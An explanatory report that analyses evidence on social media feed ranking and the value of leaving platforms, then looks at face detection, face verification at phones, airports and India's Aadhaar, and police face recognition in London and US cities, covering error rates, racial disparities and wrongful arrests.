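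The earlier version found no significant effect on time spent on X. In the published version, the cleaner feed slightly reduced that time, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Even a small loss could matter to a company that sells adverts.

### Why the results differ

The experiments contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Guess and colleagues switched off Facebook's ranking algorithm and found no effect on attitudes. Three years later, Gauthier and colleagues found the same on a different platform, but they did find an effect when they switched the algorithm on. Most people in the Facebook study had presumably used ranked feeds for years and already followed accounts those feeds had led them to.

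The outcomes also differ in how quickly they can change. A few weeks of posts may shift someone's view of a criminal investigation that began last month, whereas party loyalty builds up over decades. This fits the finding that partisanship did not change on X, but not the result of Piccardi and colleagues, who did shift feelings towards the other party. However, their treatment was much more concentrated. Hostile posts made up roughly a tenth of the content in participants' feeds, and the treatment removed about 91% of them. They also recruited only people whose feeds contained some politics. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have offset each other.

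Milli and colleagues asked people how each tweet made them feel just after they had read it, when an effect should be largest. An irritating post can make someone dislike the other party for a minute without affecting their opinion of that party a month later.

This evidence does not establish how Facebook's ranking affects people who are new to it. An experiment to test that would need people who had never used a ranked feed, and there are now few such adults in rich countries.

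### Paying people to leave

All of these experiments kept people on the platform and changed the order or selection of posts. Other experiments paid people to leave it, which measures the effect of the whole service, including messages, event invitations and photographs of friends. Gauthier and colleagues summarise two such experiments on Facebook. Leaving the site in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving it during the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, though not by enough to meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

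Leaving a platform such as Facebook may have political effects even where switching to a chronological feed has none, because people who leave no longer see posts from the accounts they follow. Those effects should not be attributed to ranking, since a chronological feed would also show those posts.

People generally want to be paid to leave social media, as the median valuation of about $48 a month for Facebook showed. But other research has found that using social media can harm well-being and mental health. It would be odd for rational people to demand payment to give up something that makes them less happy. Habit is one explanation. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, offer another that doesn't depend on people lacking self-control.

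### When everyone leaves together

A student may use Instagram mainly because everyone else does. She would miss party invitations and jokes if she quit alone, but not if the whole campus quit. The payment she would require to quit alone therefore includes compensation for being left out, a loss that the platform itself creates.

Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked each one to value four weeks without TikTok or Instagram under different conditions. As with the Facebook valuation, the researchers might act on the answers, which discouraged bluffing. These were the averages for people who used the platform:

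| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when all other participants at the university had been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants, themselves included, to leave | $24 | $6 |

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that students wanted to be paid to leave a platform by themselves (first row), but on average would have paid for everyone to leave together (last row). This was true of 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users. Among users who would rather see their platform gone, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for still using it. Students who didn't use the platforms were willing to pay even more to remove them.

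The average user is $24 worse off when everybody uses TikTok than she would be if nobody had it. If she left while everyone else stayed, she would be another $55 worse off, or $79 in total, so staying is the better choice for her.

The second row is harder to explain. Taken literally, it implies that the average TikTok user would be $63 better off if the others left and she kept the app ($39 plus $24). Bursztyn and colleagues link this to evidence that people enjoy having things that others lack. Students may also have answered the last question partly on principle, because they think a campus with less scrolling would be a better place.

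To check for a general dislike of technology, the researchers asked users of phone maps the same questions. These users valued maps less when everyone would lose them, but the value stayed large and positive. A dislike of all apps therefore probably doesn't explain the social media results, though a dislike of social media in particular still could.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact sums. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who did may have been unusually keen on a break. The group deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students joined, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely gave more negative valuations, so the researchers consider their estimates conservative. The Instagram average is close to zero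 in any case. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app, although the choices of 60% implied that they would pay to remove it from campus.

Even so, the experiment shows a serious weakness in valuations based on willingness to accept. The usual question holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, so it correctly measures what one person would lose by quitting, but the sum of the answers isn't the value of the service to society. That sum is too high if the service makes life worse for people who don't use it, and in this sample correcting for that turned a benefit into a loss. The $48 valuation of Facebook can therefore no longer count as proof that it benefits society, although a sample of college students in 2023 can't establish that it does net harm. The valuations of search engines are probably more reliable, since being the only person without one doesn't mean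 being left out socially.

Bursztyn and colleagues argue that their results strengthen the case for restricting design features, including algorithmic ones, that make people afraid of being left out. That is reasonable, but their experiment did not vary any such feature. A chronological Instagram would still show a student posts about a party she wasn't invited to. To learn how much ranking contributes to the trap they describe, researchers would have to ask the same questions about a version of the platform without ranking.

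### From one user to a whole society

Every feed experiment described here changed what a small number of people saw while millions of others kept their usual feeds. The experimental and comparison groups therefore both used a platform that ranking had already shaped. If angry posts reach more readers, politicians and newspapers have reason to write more of them, and those posts appear in chronological feeds too. Comparing the two feeds does not measure this effect because it is present in both. Milli and colleagues make the same point about their audit and the Facebook study.

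People also influence one another. A man who turns against the Trump investigations after seven weeks on X may persuade his wife, who has never used it, or may push her toward the opposite view. Multiplying one person in 18 by the number of American X users therefore wouldn't give the algorithm's effect on public opinion. The true effect could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates giving all users a chronological feed. In the simulation, engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, but it rose in about a third of the months. The simulation does not show how politicians or newspapers would adapt.

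Paying a whole campus to leave TikTok would come closer to a real test, although its students would still live in a country where many people use it. A stronger test would assign entire regions to different feeds for a year or more and compare how people there voted, what local newspapers printed and how neighbours got on. Only the platforms could run such a test, and few governments would willingly let a company experiment on their elections.

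## Face detection in cameras, and face checks on phones and at borders

Researchers can count a face detector's errors directly because a photograph either contains a face or doesn't, whereas a feed has no correct order. Working out what the detector has changed for people is harder. Most uses save a second or two on something people could already do, while a few do work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

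### Finding a face

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) described a face detector fast enough for live video. The detector slides a 24-pixel square window across a grey picture and checks at each position whether the window contains a face. It then repeats the scan with larger windows to catch larger faces.

Inside the window, the program looks for simple patterns of light and dark by adding up the brightness in one rectangle and subtracting the total for the rectangle next to it. The first pattern Viola and Jones's program learned to use compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, because eyes are usually darker. The second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

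Adding up every pixel each time would be slow, so the program first makes a table that gives, for each point in the picture, the total brightness of everything above and to the left of it. It can then find the total brightness inside any rectangle with four look-ups, which take no longer for a big rectangle than for a small one. If the totals at the rectangle's corners are 900 (bottom right), 500 (bottom left), 400 (top right) and 200 (top left), the brightness inside is 900 − 500 − 400 + 200 = 200.

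More than 180,000 such patterns fit in the window, and most are useless. To choose among them, Viola and Jones used 4,916 pictures of faces, their mirror images, and thousands of windows without faces. The AdaBoost training procedure finds the pattern that best separates the two sets, gives more weight to the examples that pattern misclassified, and then looks for the next one. Even the patterns it picks early are wrong 10% to 30% of the time, but a weighted vote of many patterns is far more accurate.

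The finished detector has 6,061 patterns arranged in a cascade of 38 stages. The first stage checks one pattern, the second checks ten, and the program rejects a window as soon as it fails a stage. Nearly all windows contain no face and fail early, so the program checks only about ten patterns per window on average.

No single stage has to be good at rejecting windows without faces. If each stage kept 99.8% of the faces and let through 70% of the other windows, all 38 together would keep 93% of the faces and only about one in 770,000 of the other windows. The real detector did about that well on a standard set of 130 pictures, finding 92.9% of the 507 faces and raising 95 false alarms in 75 million windows.

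This detector was about 15 times faster than the quickest of the best earlier detectors, though not clearly more accurate. It processed 15 small pictures a second on an ordinary computer and two a second on a handheld one. That made face detection practical in a camera, which has to respond while people are still posing.

Viola and Jones trained their detector only on upright faces looking at the camera. Neural networks learn their own patterns instead of choosing from a list of rectangles, and they cope much better with faces that are turned, tilted or partly covered. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) reports that current programs matched a photograph of him in full profile to his 2004 portrait, stored among those of 12 million other people. This suggests that they can also detect a face turned fully sideways,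 since they could hardly match a face without first finding it.

### Detection without recognition

A camera without face detection often focuses on whatever is nearest or in the middle of the frame. If two friends stand on either side of a distant tower, it may focus on the tower and leave them blurred. A camera with face detection can focus on the friends and set the exposure for their skin instead of the bright sky. A careful photographer could always do this by hand, so detection mainly helps people who don't know how or don't have time.

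Almost every phone camera now detects faces. We can infer that detection is cheap to include and seldom spoils a picture, since manufacturers would otherwise have dropped it or left it switched off. But its widespread use doesn't show how many pictures it has improved. To measure that, someone would have to give people the same camera with detection on or off and count the blurred faces in the photographs they kept.

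Face detection can also help sort photographs by picking out those with people in them, though making an album of one particular person requires comparing faces as well. Few people with 20,000 photographs will ever label them by hand instead.

Blurring faces in street-level maps is more plausibly something new. A company that photographs the streets of whole countries collects far more faces than its staff could find and blur. Without a detector, it would have to blur everything at head height, publish strangers' faces or not publish at all. Missing the face of somebody leaving a clinic can do more harm than blurring a face on a poster, so it makes sense to set the detector to accept many false alarms.

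### Comparing two faces

In face verification, a program first detects and straightens the face. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers called a template. The network is trained to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and different templates for different people. The program compares the new template with the stored one and accepts the person if the similarity score reaches a threshold.

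Real templates contain many numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the template stored on a woman's phone is (0.8, 0.6), and today's picture of her gives (0.6, 0.8). One common method multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds the results, which gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Her sister's face gives (1, 0) and scores 0.80. With a threshold of 0.9, the phone unlocks for the owner and stays locked for her sister. At 0.75 it unlocks for both, and at 0.97 it unlocks for neither.

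A stricter threshold therefore produces fewer false accepts, in which the wrong person gets through, but more false rejects, in which the right person doesn't. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on a 2026 round of NIST's tests, which cover more than 350 algorithms. The algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs wrongly rejected 1.08% of people when its threshold allowed one false accept in a million comparisons. The first row below applies those rates to an imaginary airport that sees 100,000 honest travellers and ten impostors a day. The error rates in the other two rows are invented.

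| Threshold | False accepts | False rejects | Honest travellers refused per day | Average wait until an impostor gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.08% | 1,080 | 274 years |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 2.7 years |
| Loose | 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 200 | 10 days |

The medium setting spares 580 travellers a day and, on these numbers, carries very little risk, though the risk from a real impostor is higher. He would borrow the passport of someone who looks like him, so his chance of getting through would be much higher than the average for two strangers. Grother says the threshold is a matter of policy for whoever runs the system.

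Face-matching software has become much better. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one of those gave the photographs a score that 48% of pairs of different people would equal or exceed. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them with scores that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. This is only one pair of photographs, but NIST's tests show the same broad improvement.

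Photo quality still limits the accuracy of face checks. According to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*, the best algorithms in NIST's tests had already reached false rejection rates of 0.25% to 0.35% several years ago, but those tests used visa photographs and police mugshots taken under controlled conditions. Faces are harder to match when travellers are tired or lit from above.

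### Unlocking a phone

Face checks on phones are a convenience that saves at most a little time per unlock over a code or a fingerprint. If someone unlocks her phone 60 times a day and a face check is 1.5 seconds faster than typing the code, she saves 90 seconds a day, or about nine hours a year. She may save no time compared with a fingerprint sensor, which is the best alternative.

Grother notes Apple's claim that a stranger's face has about a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking one of its phones. A single random guess at a six-digit code has the same chance. Apple says the risk is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. About 0.7% of Americans, or roughly one in 140, have an identical twin, to whom the one-in-a-million figure does not apply.

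A phone with a face check still accepts the code, so a thief has two ways in instead of one. The face check can still make the phone safer in practice, because its owner types the code less often in front of strangers and may put up with a longer one. It could also persuade people to lock phones they would otherwise have left unlocked, which might matter more than the seconds saved. A rise in the share of locked phones wouldn't prove that face checks had this effect, because fingerprint sensors spread first and also made unlocking easier. A fall in thefts would be even weaker evidence, because manufacturers also made stolen phones harder to reuse by letting owners lock them remotely.

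Indians approved 611 million payments with a fingerprint or face instead of a PIN in June 2026, according to ANI's *Biometric UPI Payments Cross 600 Million Transactions* (2026). The payments were worth 254 billion rupees, an average of about 416 rupees each. The count doesn't separate faces from fingerprints. It also doesn't measure how much people benefited, and most of them could presumably have typed the PIN.

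### Airports

Without face verification software, an airport border officer has to compare the traveller with the passport photograph. People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces. Grother rates current software as far superior to them, especially when they are tired or hurried, as border officers often are. Verification software may therefore have improved security more than speed. But it has a weakness, because some countries let applicants submit their own passport photographs. An applicant can blend his face with an accomplice's, and the resulting picture may match both men at the gate.

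The best recent timings come from US Department of Homeland Security tests with more than 1,600 volunteers. Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that the machines at airport security checkpoints took an average of 23 seconds to check a person's identity. To work out how much time the machines save, we would also need to time an officer checking the same people and documents. Even if the machines are faster, travellers might not get through security sooner. A desk that takes 23 seconds per person can check about 156 people an hour, but if the baggage scanner behind it handles only 120, travellers will wait at the scanner instead.

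Matching worked for 98% of Black volunteers, the lowest rate of any group, and for more than 99% of white volunteers, according to the news site MeriTalk. It therefore failed at least about twice as often for Black volunteers as for white ones. The department found no significant variation between groups, but this finding is weak reassurance if the test was too small to detect such a gap. ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech* says the department's test of its border systems was designed to detect only differences of 5% or more.

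The worst failures were in detection, the older and supposedly easier task, which comes before matching. In a prototype for the PreCheck programme for pre-approved travellers, the step that confirms a face is present before taking the picture worked only 88% to 97% of the time, and less often for people with darker skin. The department's remedy was to let someone take the picture manually, which adds two or three seconds, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*.

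Volunteers in a test also differ from travellers rushing to catch a flight. GAO's *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that accuracy had improved in laboratories but that gaps remained in knowledge of real-world performance. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, tried to fill these gaps with a survey, collecting 420 reports from travellers at 91 American airports between March 2024 and June 2025. According to the University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology*, officers had told only 1% of the travellers aloud that they could refuse the scan, and 67% of those who refused reported verbal abuse, public shaming or extra scrutiny. People with a complaint were probably more likely to respond, so the share among all travellers who refuse may be lower than 67%.

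### Which errors fall on whom

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false rejects and false accepts have different causes. Differences between groups in false reject rates come mostly from bad photographs. A camera may underexpose dark skin, or photograph short people from above and tall people from below. Better lighting and an adjustable camera can fix much of this.

False matches are more common for some groups than others even when the photographs are perfect, partly because some groups appear too rarely in the training pictures. In Grother's results for one algorithm at a single threshold, two different men aged 20 to 35 who were both born in Poland had about a 1 in 24,000 chance of a false match. For two men of the same ages born in Ghana, the chance was about 1 in 1,550, more than 15 times as high. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights reports in *Civil Rights Implications of FRT*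 (2024) that even the most accurate algorithms are likely to produce more false matches for women, for older people, and for anyone who is Black or has East Asian ancestry, with Black women especially affected.

A false match on a phone unlocks it for a stranger, so phones are less secure for people in groups with higher false match rates. When police search a crowd for wanted people, a false match can lead them to pursue an innocent person.

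### Identity checks in India

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, links a number to each person's fingerprints, irises and face. It handles about 100 million checks a day, and its managers are preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (IANS, 2026). These totals cover every kind of check, so the number of face checks is smaller. Face checks are becoming easier to add to other services. *UIDAI expands Aadhaar face authentication with native SDK, developer sandbox* (Macdonald, 2026) describes new software that lets people complete one without leaving the app they are using.

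Aadhaar's chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, says verification lets people establish trust "at a distance and at a very low cost". A code sent by text message shows only that someone is holding the right phone, and a fingerprint check against a national database generally needs a separate scanner. A face check needs only the phone's camera, so a pensioner could prove who she is from a village with no office. Checking identity remotely also makes fraud easier. Pictures of faces are easier to get than fingerprints, because people post them online, and a remote system has to detect whether the camera is pointed at a person or a video.

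The harm from a wrong refusal depends on what happens next. A phone's owner can enter the code instead, and a traveller at an airport can go to an officer. *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026) reports that from 1 October 2026, Indian households need a biometric check to get subsidised refills of cooking gas. A family wrongly refused could lose the subsidy or go without gas.

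Face checks don't fail at random. If they did, and 1% of attempts failed, three tries would cut wrongful refusals to one in a million. But someone whose face has changed since the stored photograph was taken is likely to fail all three times, and again next month. People photographed as teenagers are especially at risk. In a NIST test of searches through 1.6 million people, one algorithm missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored picture dated from their early teens, ten years before. Checking a single claimed identity is easier than searching, so those rates would be lower at a gas dealer's counter, but the same people would tend to fail. For them, being able to use another proof of identity matters more than whether the average error rate is 1% or 0.5%.

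## Face recognition by police in Britain and the United States

A border gate compares a traveller's face with one photograph. Police who use face recognition usually have no name to check, so they compare a face with thousands or millions of stored ones, and each comparison adds a chance of error. Suppose a police list holds 10,000 faces. At a threshold that allows one false match in a million comparisons, which is strict for a border gate, about 1% of people who are not on the list would match somebody on it. A million such passers-by would set off about 10,000 false alerts, so police need a much stricter threshold than a border gate.

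In live recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. If a score exceeds the threshold, nearby officers get an alert, compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live recognition more than any other British force.

In a retrospective search, police start with a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's camera, and search a database for similar faces. The Metropolitan Police searches its photographs of people it has held in custody. New York's police compare the picture with arrest and parole photographs, according to the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026).

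Errors in a retrospective search can do more harm than errors in live recognition. When a live camera wrongly flags someone, that person is in front of the officers and can show them a passport. In a retrospective search, the picture may be blurred, and officers may not meet the suspect until they arrest him.

### London's error rates

Between September 2024 and September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police deployed live face recognition 203 times and scanned 3,147,436 faces. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports 2,077 alerts, ten of them false, and 962 arrests.

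| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face scanned | 10 ÷ 3,147,436 | 0.0003%, or 1 in about 315,000 |
| False alerts per alert | 10 ÷ 2,077 | 0.5%, or 1 in about 208 |
| Arrests per alert | 962 ÷ 2,077 | 46% |
| Faces scanned per arrest | 3,147,436 ÷ 962 | about 3,270 |

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) quotes the chance that the system wrongly flags a given passer-by. That rate is about 1,500 times lower than the chance that a given alert identifies the wrong person, though both rates are correct.

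The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past. If 20 of them had passed the cameras instead of 2,067, ten of 30 alerts would have been false, but the rate of false alerts per face would hardly have changed. In 2020, when the Met used the cameras only three times, 87.5% of its alerts were false, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. By 2025 the share was 0.56%.

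London's false alert rate is well within the national standard, but that standard is lax. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives the standard as fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. A system that barely met it would have wrongly flagged about 3,100 passers-by in London, more than the number flagged correctly.

Neither rate includes the people on the watchlist who walked past unnoticed. To count them, someone has to send known people past the cameras. University of Cambridge researchers did this in Essex with 188 actors, and the system recognised about half of those on the watchlist, as Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. Essex uses different software from London, so the result can't be applied to London directly. If London's cameras also recognised half, its 2,067 correct alerts would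 mean that another 2,067 people on the list got past, or about 230 if the cameras recognised 90%.

A force can always reduce its false alerts by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more of the people it is looking for. A low false alert rate therefore doesn't show on its own that a system is good. The Met sets its threshold at 0.6 or above, typically 0.64.

More than half of the correct alerts (1,105 of 2,067) did not lead to an arrest. Some people are on the list so that officers can check on them. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, for example, police used the cameras to stop 30 registered sex offenders and found that three had breached their conditions.

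### Eight of the ten

Eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged were black. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

Eight out of ten is a lopsided result, even for such a small sample. If 20% of the faces scanned belonged to black people and everyone ran the same risk, the chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 13,000. If the share were 40%, the chance would be about 1 in 80. The chance exceeds the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance only if about half or more of the passers-by were black. The Met may have made a different comparison, for instance with the people on its watchlists, but the small sample isn't enough reason to dismiss the pattern.

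The pattern also does not prove that the software is at fault. The system can only confuse a passer-by with somebody on the watchlist, and it mostly confuses people who look alike. If young black men are over-represented on the list, more young black men in the street will set off false alerts, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The higher false match rates that NIST found for black people in its tests could also contribute.

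The Essex test produced a similar imbalance. Four of the six people the system misidentified were black, although black people made up a quarter of the sample. The researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If errors were unrelated to race, four or more of six would involve black people about 4% of the time. Essex Police nevertheless says that neither of its two studies found evidence of disproportionate false identification.

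Essex Police paused its face recognition cameras because the Cambridge researchers also found that the system was better at recognising black people on the watchlist than white people, so white offenders were more likely to be missed. The difference was statistically significant. The National Physical Laboratory, a government measurement institute, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Essex consulted its software supplier, chose a threshold at which the laboratory had found no significant bias, and said it was confident that it could resume using the cameras.

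With so few false alerts, where the police use the cameras probably affects black Londoners more than the software's mistakes do. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, counts 145 deployments in 2025 in wards with a smaller white share of the population than the London average, and 86 in the other wards. Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, wants the Met to stop using the cameras. The Met says it uses them where crime is high. Even perfectly accurate cameras would scan some communities much more than others if the Met kept using them in the same places.

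### Crime in Croydon

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police used facial recognition cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture, instead of on a van, at two points on Croydon's high street in south London. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls were 21% lower.

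The announcement gives no comparison area, so these figures don't show how much the cameras reduced crime. Suppose that offences fell from 1,000 to 895 in the pilot area and from 1,000 to 920 in a similar town centre without the pilot. The difference-in-differences estimate would then be 25 fewer offences instead of 105. Crime may well have been falling elsewhere, since London had recently recorded its lowest murder rate. The police credited face recognition for that too, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

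The way the Met chooses its sites makes a fall in crime more likely, even if the cameras have no effect. It chose Croydon partly because the area was a crime hotspot. Under the Met's policy, a place can qualify as a hotspot because its crime rate is unusually high or rising unusually fast. Some of these places are just having a bad year, and their crime rates tend to fall afterwards.

The baseline is also unclear because the Met had already been using live recognition in Croydon. Garbett cites the Met's figure of 249 arrests there from the start of 2024 to January 2026, of which only a little over 100 came from the new cameras. These cameras, mounted on lampposts, largely replaced cameras on vans, much as eBay's new translation system replaced an earlier one. The deployments also brought extra officers to the high street, who might deter thieves even without cameras.

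At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests take about 101 hours, so the cameras were on for about 2% of the six months. If they cut crime by a tenth, most of the effect must have come while they were off, because prolific offenders were in custody or others had been scared away. Both are possible, particularly as 61% of the offences linked to the arrests had taken place in Croydon.

Independent researchers have not found a clear effect on crime. Cardiff University researchers who evaluated earlier trials in South Wales were "unable to quantify what, if any, impact the technology had on crime prevention", according to a review reported by Computer Weekly. Big Brother Watch cites a Cambridge study that found no noticeable impact on crime in Essex during or after deployments. These results don't rule out an effect, because a van that visits a town for a few hours could have one too small to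 detect in local crime figures.

### Arrests that would have happened anyway

Arrests are easier to attribute to the cameras than falls in crime are, because officers make them minutes after an alert. But police might have arrested the same wanted person without the cameras, either days later or after a routine traffic stop months later. In that case, the benefit of the cameras is that they shorten the person's time at large and prevent the harm they would have done in it.

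That time probably varies enormously. One man arrested at the 2025 carnival had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman, and in Croydon police used the cameras to find a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years. Police were evidently not close to finding either of them otherwise. In the same pilot, officers arrested a man wanted for a rape that November. Detectives were presumably already searching hard for him, so the cameras may have saved only days or weeks, though even that could matter a great deal.

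Of the 962 people arrested in the Met's reporting year, 549 were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the Met and 85 had breached conditions such as those placed on sex offenders. (The numbers add up to 981, so some people must have been in more than one group.) Police already monitor many of the people under such conditions, so they might have found some of the breaches without the cameras. For example, one sex offender went to prison after the cameras led officers to him and they found a forbidden private browser on his phone, which an officer visiting his home could also have found.

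The Met says live face recognition saves officer time, but it has not published figures for officer hours. When Garbett asked how many officers attend a deployment, the force said it could not give exact figures. The Mayor of London told her that nobody collates specific costs because the cameras support wider operations. In 2023 the Met estimated its spending on hardware and software at £500,000.

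The figure of "one arrest every 35 minutes" is based on how long the cameras ran, not on officers' hours. If 15 officers were on the street, each arrest took almost nine officer-hours, plus the time to prepare the watchlist and process the suspect. That might still save time, since two detectives could easily spend longer visiting one man's relatives to find him. But the 15 is a guess, and the saving can't be calculated until the Met releases the actual number of officers and the hours it normally takes to find someone.

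A police force could answer most of these questions at little cost. It could list twice as many suitable places as it has vans for, send the vans to a randomly chosen half, and compare crime in the two halves. It could also leave a random selection of low-risk people off each watchlist and see how long they stayed at large, to learn how many it would have found without face recognition. The second test would be harder to defend if someone left off the list then hurt somebody.

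### Violent crime in American cities

*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), by Thaddeus Johnson and co-authors, gives the most ambitious estimate of the effect on crime, covering 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Police departments adopted face recognition in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in cities that had it with changes in those that didn't yet. They found that adoption reduced rates of serious violence and homicide, with larger reductions in cities that adopted earlier. They found no sign that it led to over-policing or widened racial gaps in arrests for violent offences.

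This is better evidence than the Croydon figure because it includes comparison cities. The main doubt is why some departments bought the software when they did. A department that buys face recognition may also be installing cameras, hiring analysts and opening a control room, and the estimated effect of face recognition would include the effects of these changes unless the researchers could account for them. Their test for parallel trends offers only limited reassurance.

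Johnson and co-authors read the larger reductions among early adopters as a sign that the benefits grow with time. We would expect that pattern if detectives gradually learned to use the tool. But the software was poor in the early years, and early adopters may have been richer or better-run departments whose crime rates would have fallen anyway.

Police departments that have the software may also rarely use it. Detroit's police used face recognition nine times in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit. That was 91% less than in 2023, so they used it about 100 times that year, in a city with thousands of violent crimes. A hundred searches can help solve some terrible cases, but they probably wouldn't noticeably lower a city's rate of violence unless the people caught were unusually dangerous. The department has no figures on how many arrests or convictions the searches led to.

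Other American studies are inconclusive. Gao, in a student thesis, compared Chicago with Milwaukee and found a link between face recognition and vehicle theft but none with seven other kinds of crime, including homicide and robbery. With eight outcomes, the chance of at least one spurious link at the usual significance threshold is about a third. Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that departments with face recognition arrested more black people and fewer white people than similar departments without it. The later study, which followed each city over time, found no such widening of the racial gap, but it covered only violent offences. The 2016 comparison covers a single year, so the departments with the software may already have differed in whom they arrested before they adopted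 it.

### Wrongful arrests

Detroit's police ran fewer face recognition searches after three misidentifications led to lawsuits and a 2024 settlement tightened the rules, Biometric Update reports in *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. In the best-known case, officers arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. The software had matched a poor still from the shop's camera with an old driving-licence photograph of him. A security contractor who had seen only the footage then picked him out of six photographs.

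The second step, asking a witness to identify the match, added almost no evidence, although it looked like confirmation. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like the figure in a blurred picture to fool a witness. A database of a million photographs will contain about ten such people, and the software is very good at finding them. If police put one of them in a line-up beside five men chosen with less care for resemblance, the witness will probably pick him, whether or not he was there. In Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency*, a man arrested in New Jersey after a match with robbery footage described the practice as "window-shopping for a suspect".

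The Detroit settlement addresses this error by barring police from arresting someone solely because of a face recognition result or a line-up that followed straight from one. Officers need evidence that doesn't depend on what the person looks like, such as a phone's location or a fingerprint.

The Met states that no false alert from its live cameras has ever led to an arrest. But Wilding and Booth describe a man in Britain whom police arrested for burglary after the software used in a retrospective search confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. The burglary took place 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited. Nobody has a reliable count of such arrests in either country. Cases usually become public because someone sued or a journalist found them, so the known cases are a minimum.

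A false alert can be unpleasant even without an arrest. In February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a black volunteer with a group that works to prevent youth violence. The system had matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Garbett writes that they held him for 30 minutes, until he showed them a photograph of his passport. The brother of someone on a watchlist may set off the same alert every time he passes a camera, so an average error rate may understate his risk.

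### The dispute over the law

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court and lost on 21 April 2026. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court considered whether the Met's policy of September 2024 left officers too free to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. In an earlier case against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal had found that the rules lacked clear limits on both. The High Court found that the Met's rules set such limits. They allow live recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, for protective security, or at places where intelligence suggests a particular person will be.

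Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, responded that the technology "works" and that the courts had confirmed its use was lawful. The judgment supports only the second claim. The judges said they were not concerned with the merits of face recognition as a policing tool, and they refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness because these were irrelevant to the legal question. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, or that it breached the police's duty to promote equality. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

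Garbett opposes the cameras partly on principle. She compares scanning a face in the street to taking a fingerprint from everyone who goes shopping, and would oppose it even if it reduced crime. She also objects to how the Met uses the cameras. Its watchlists keep growing, and at one deployment in July 2024 the list held nearly 50 faces for each face scanned. Officers told her that no missing people were on the lists, and the most common arrests are for theft and related offences.

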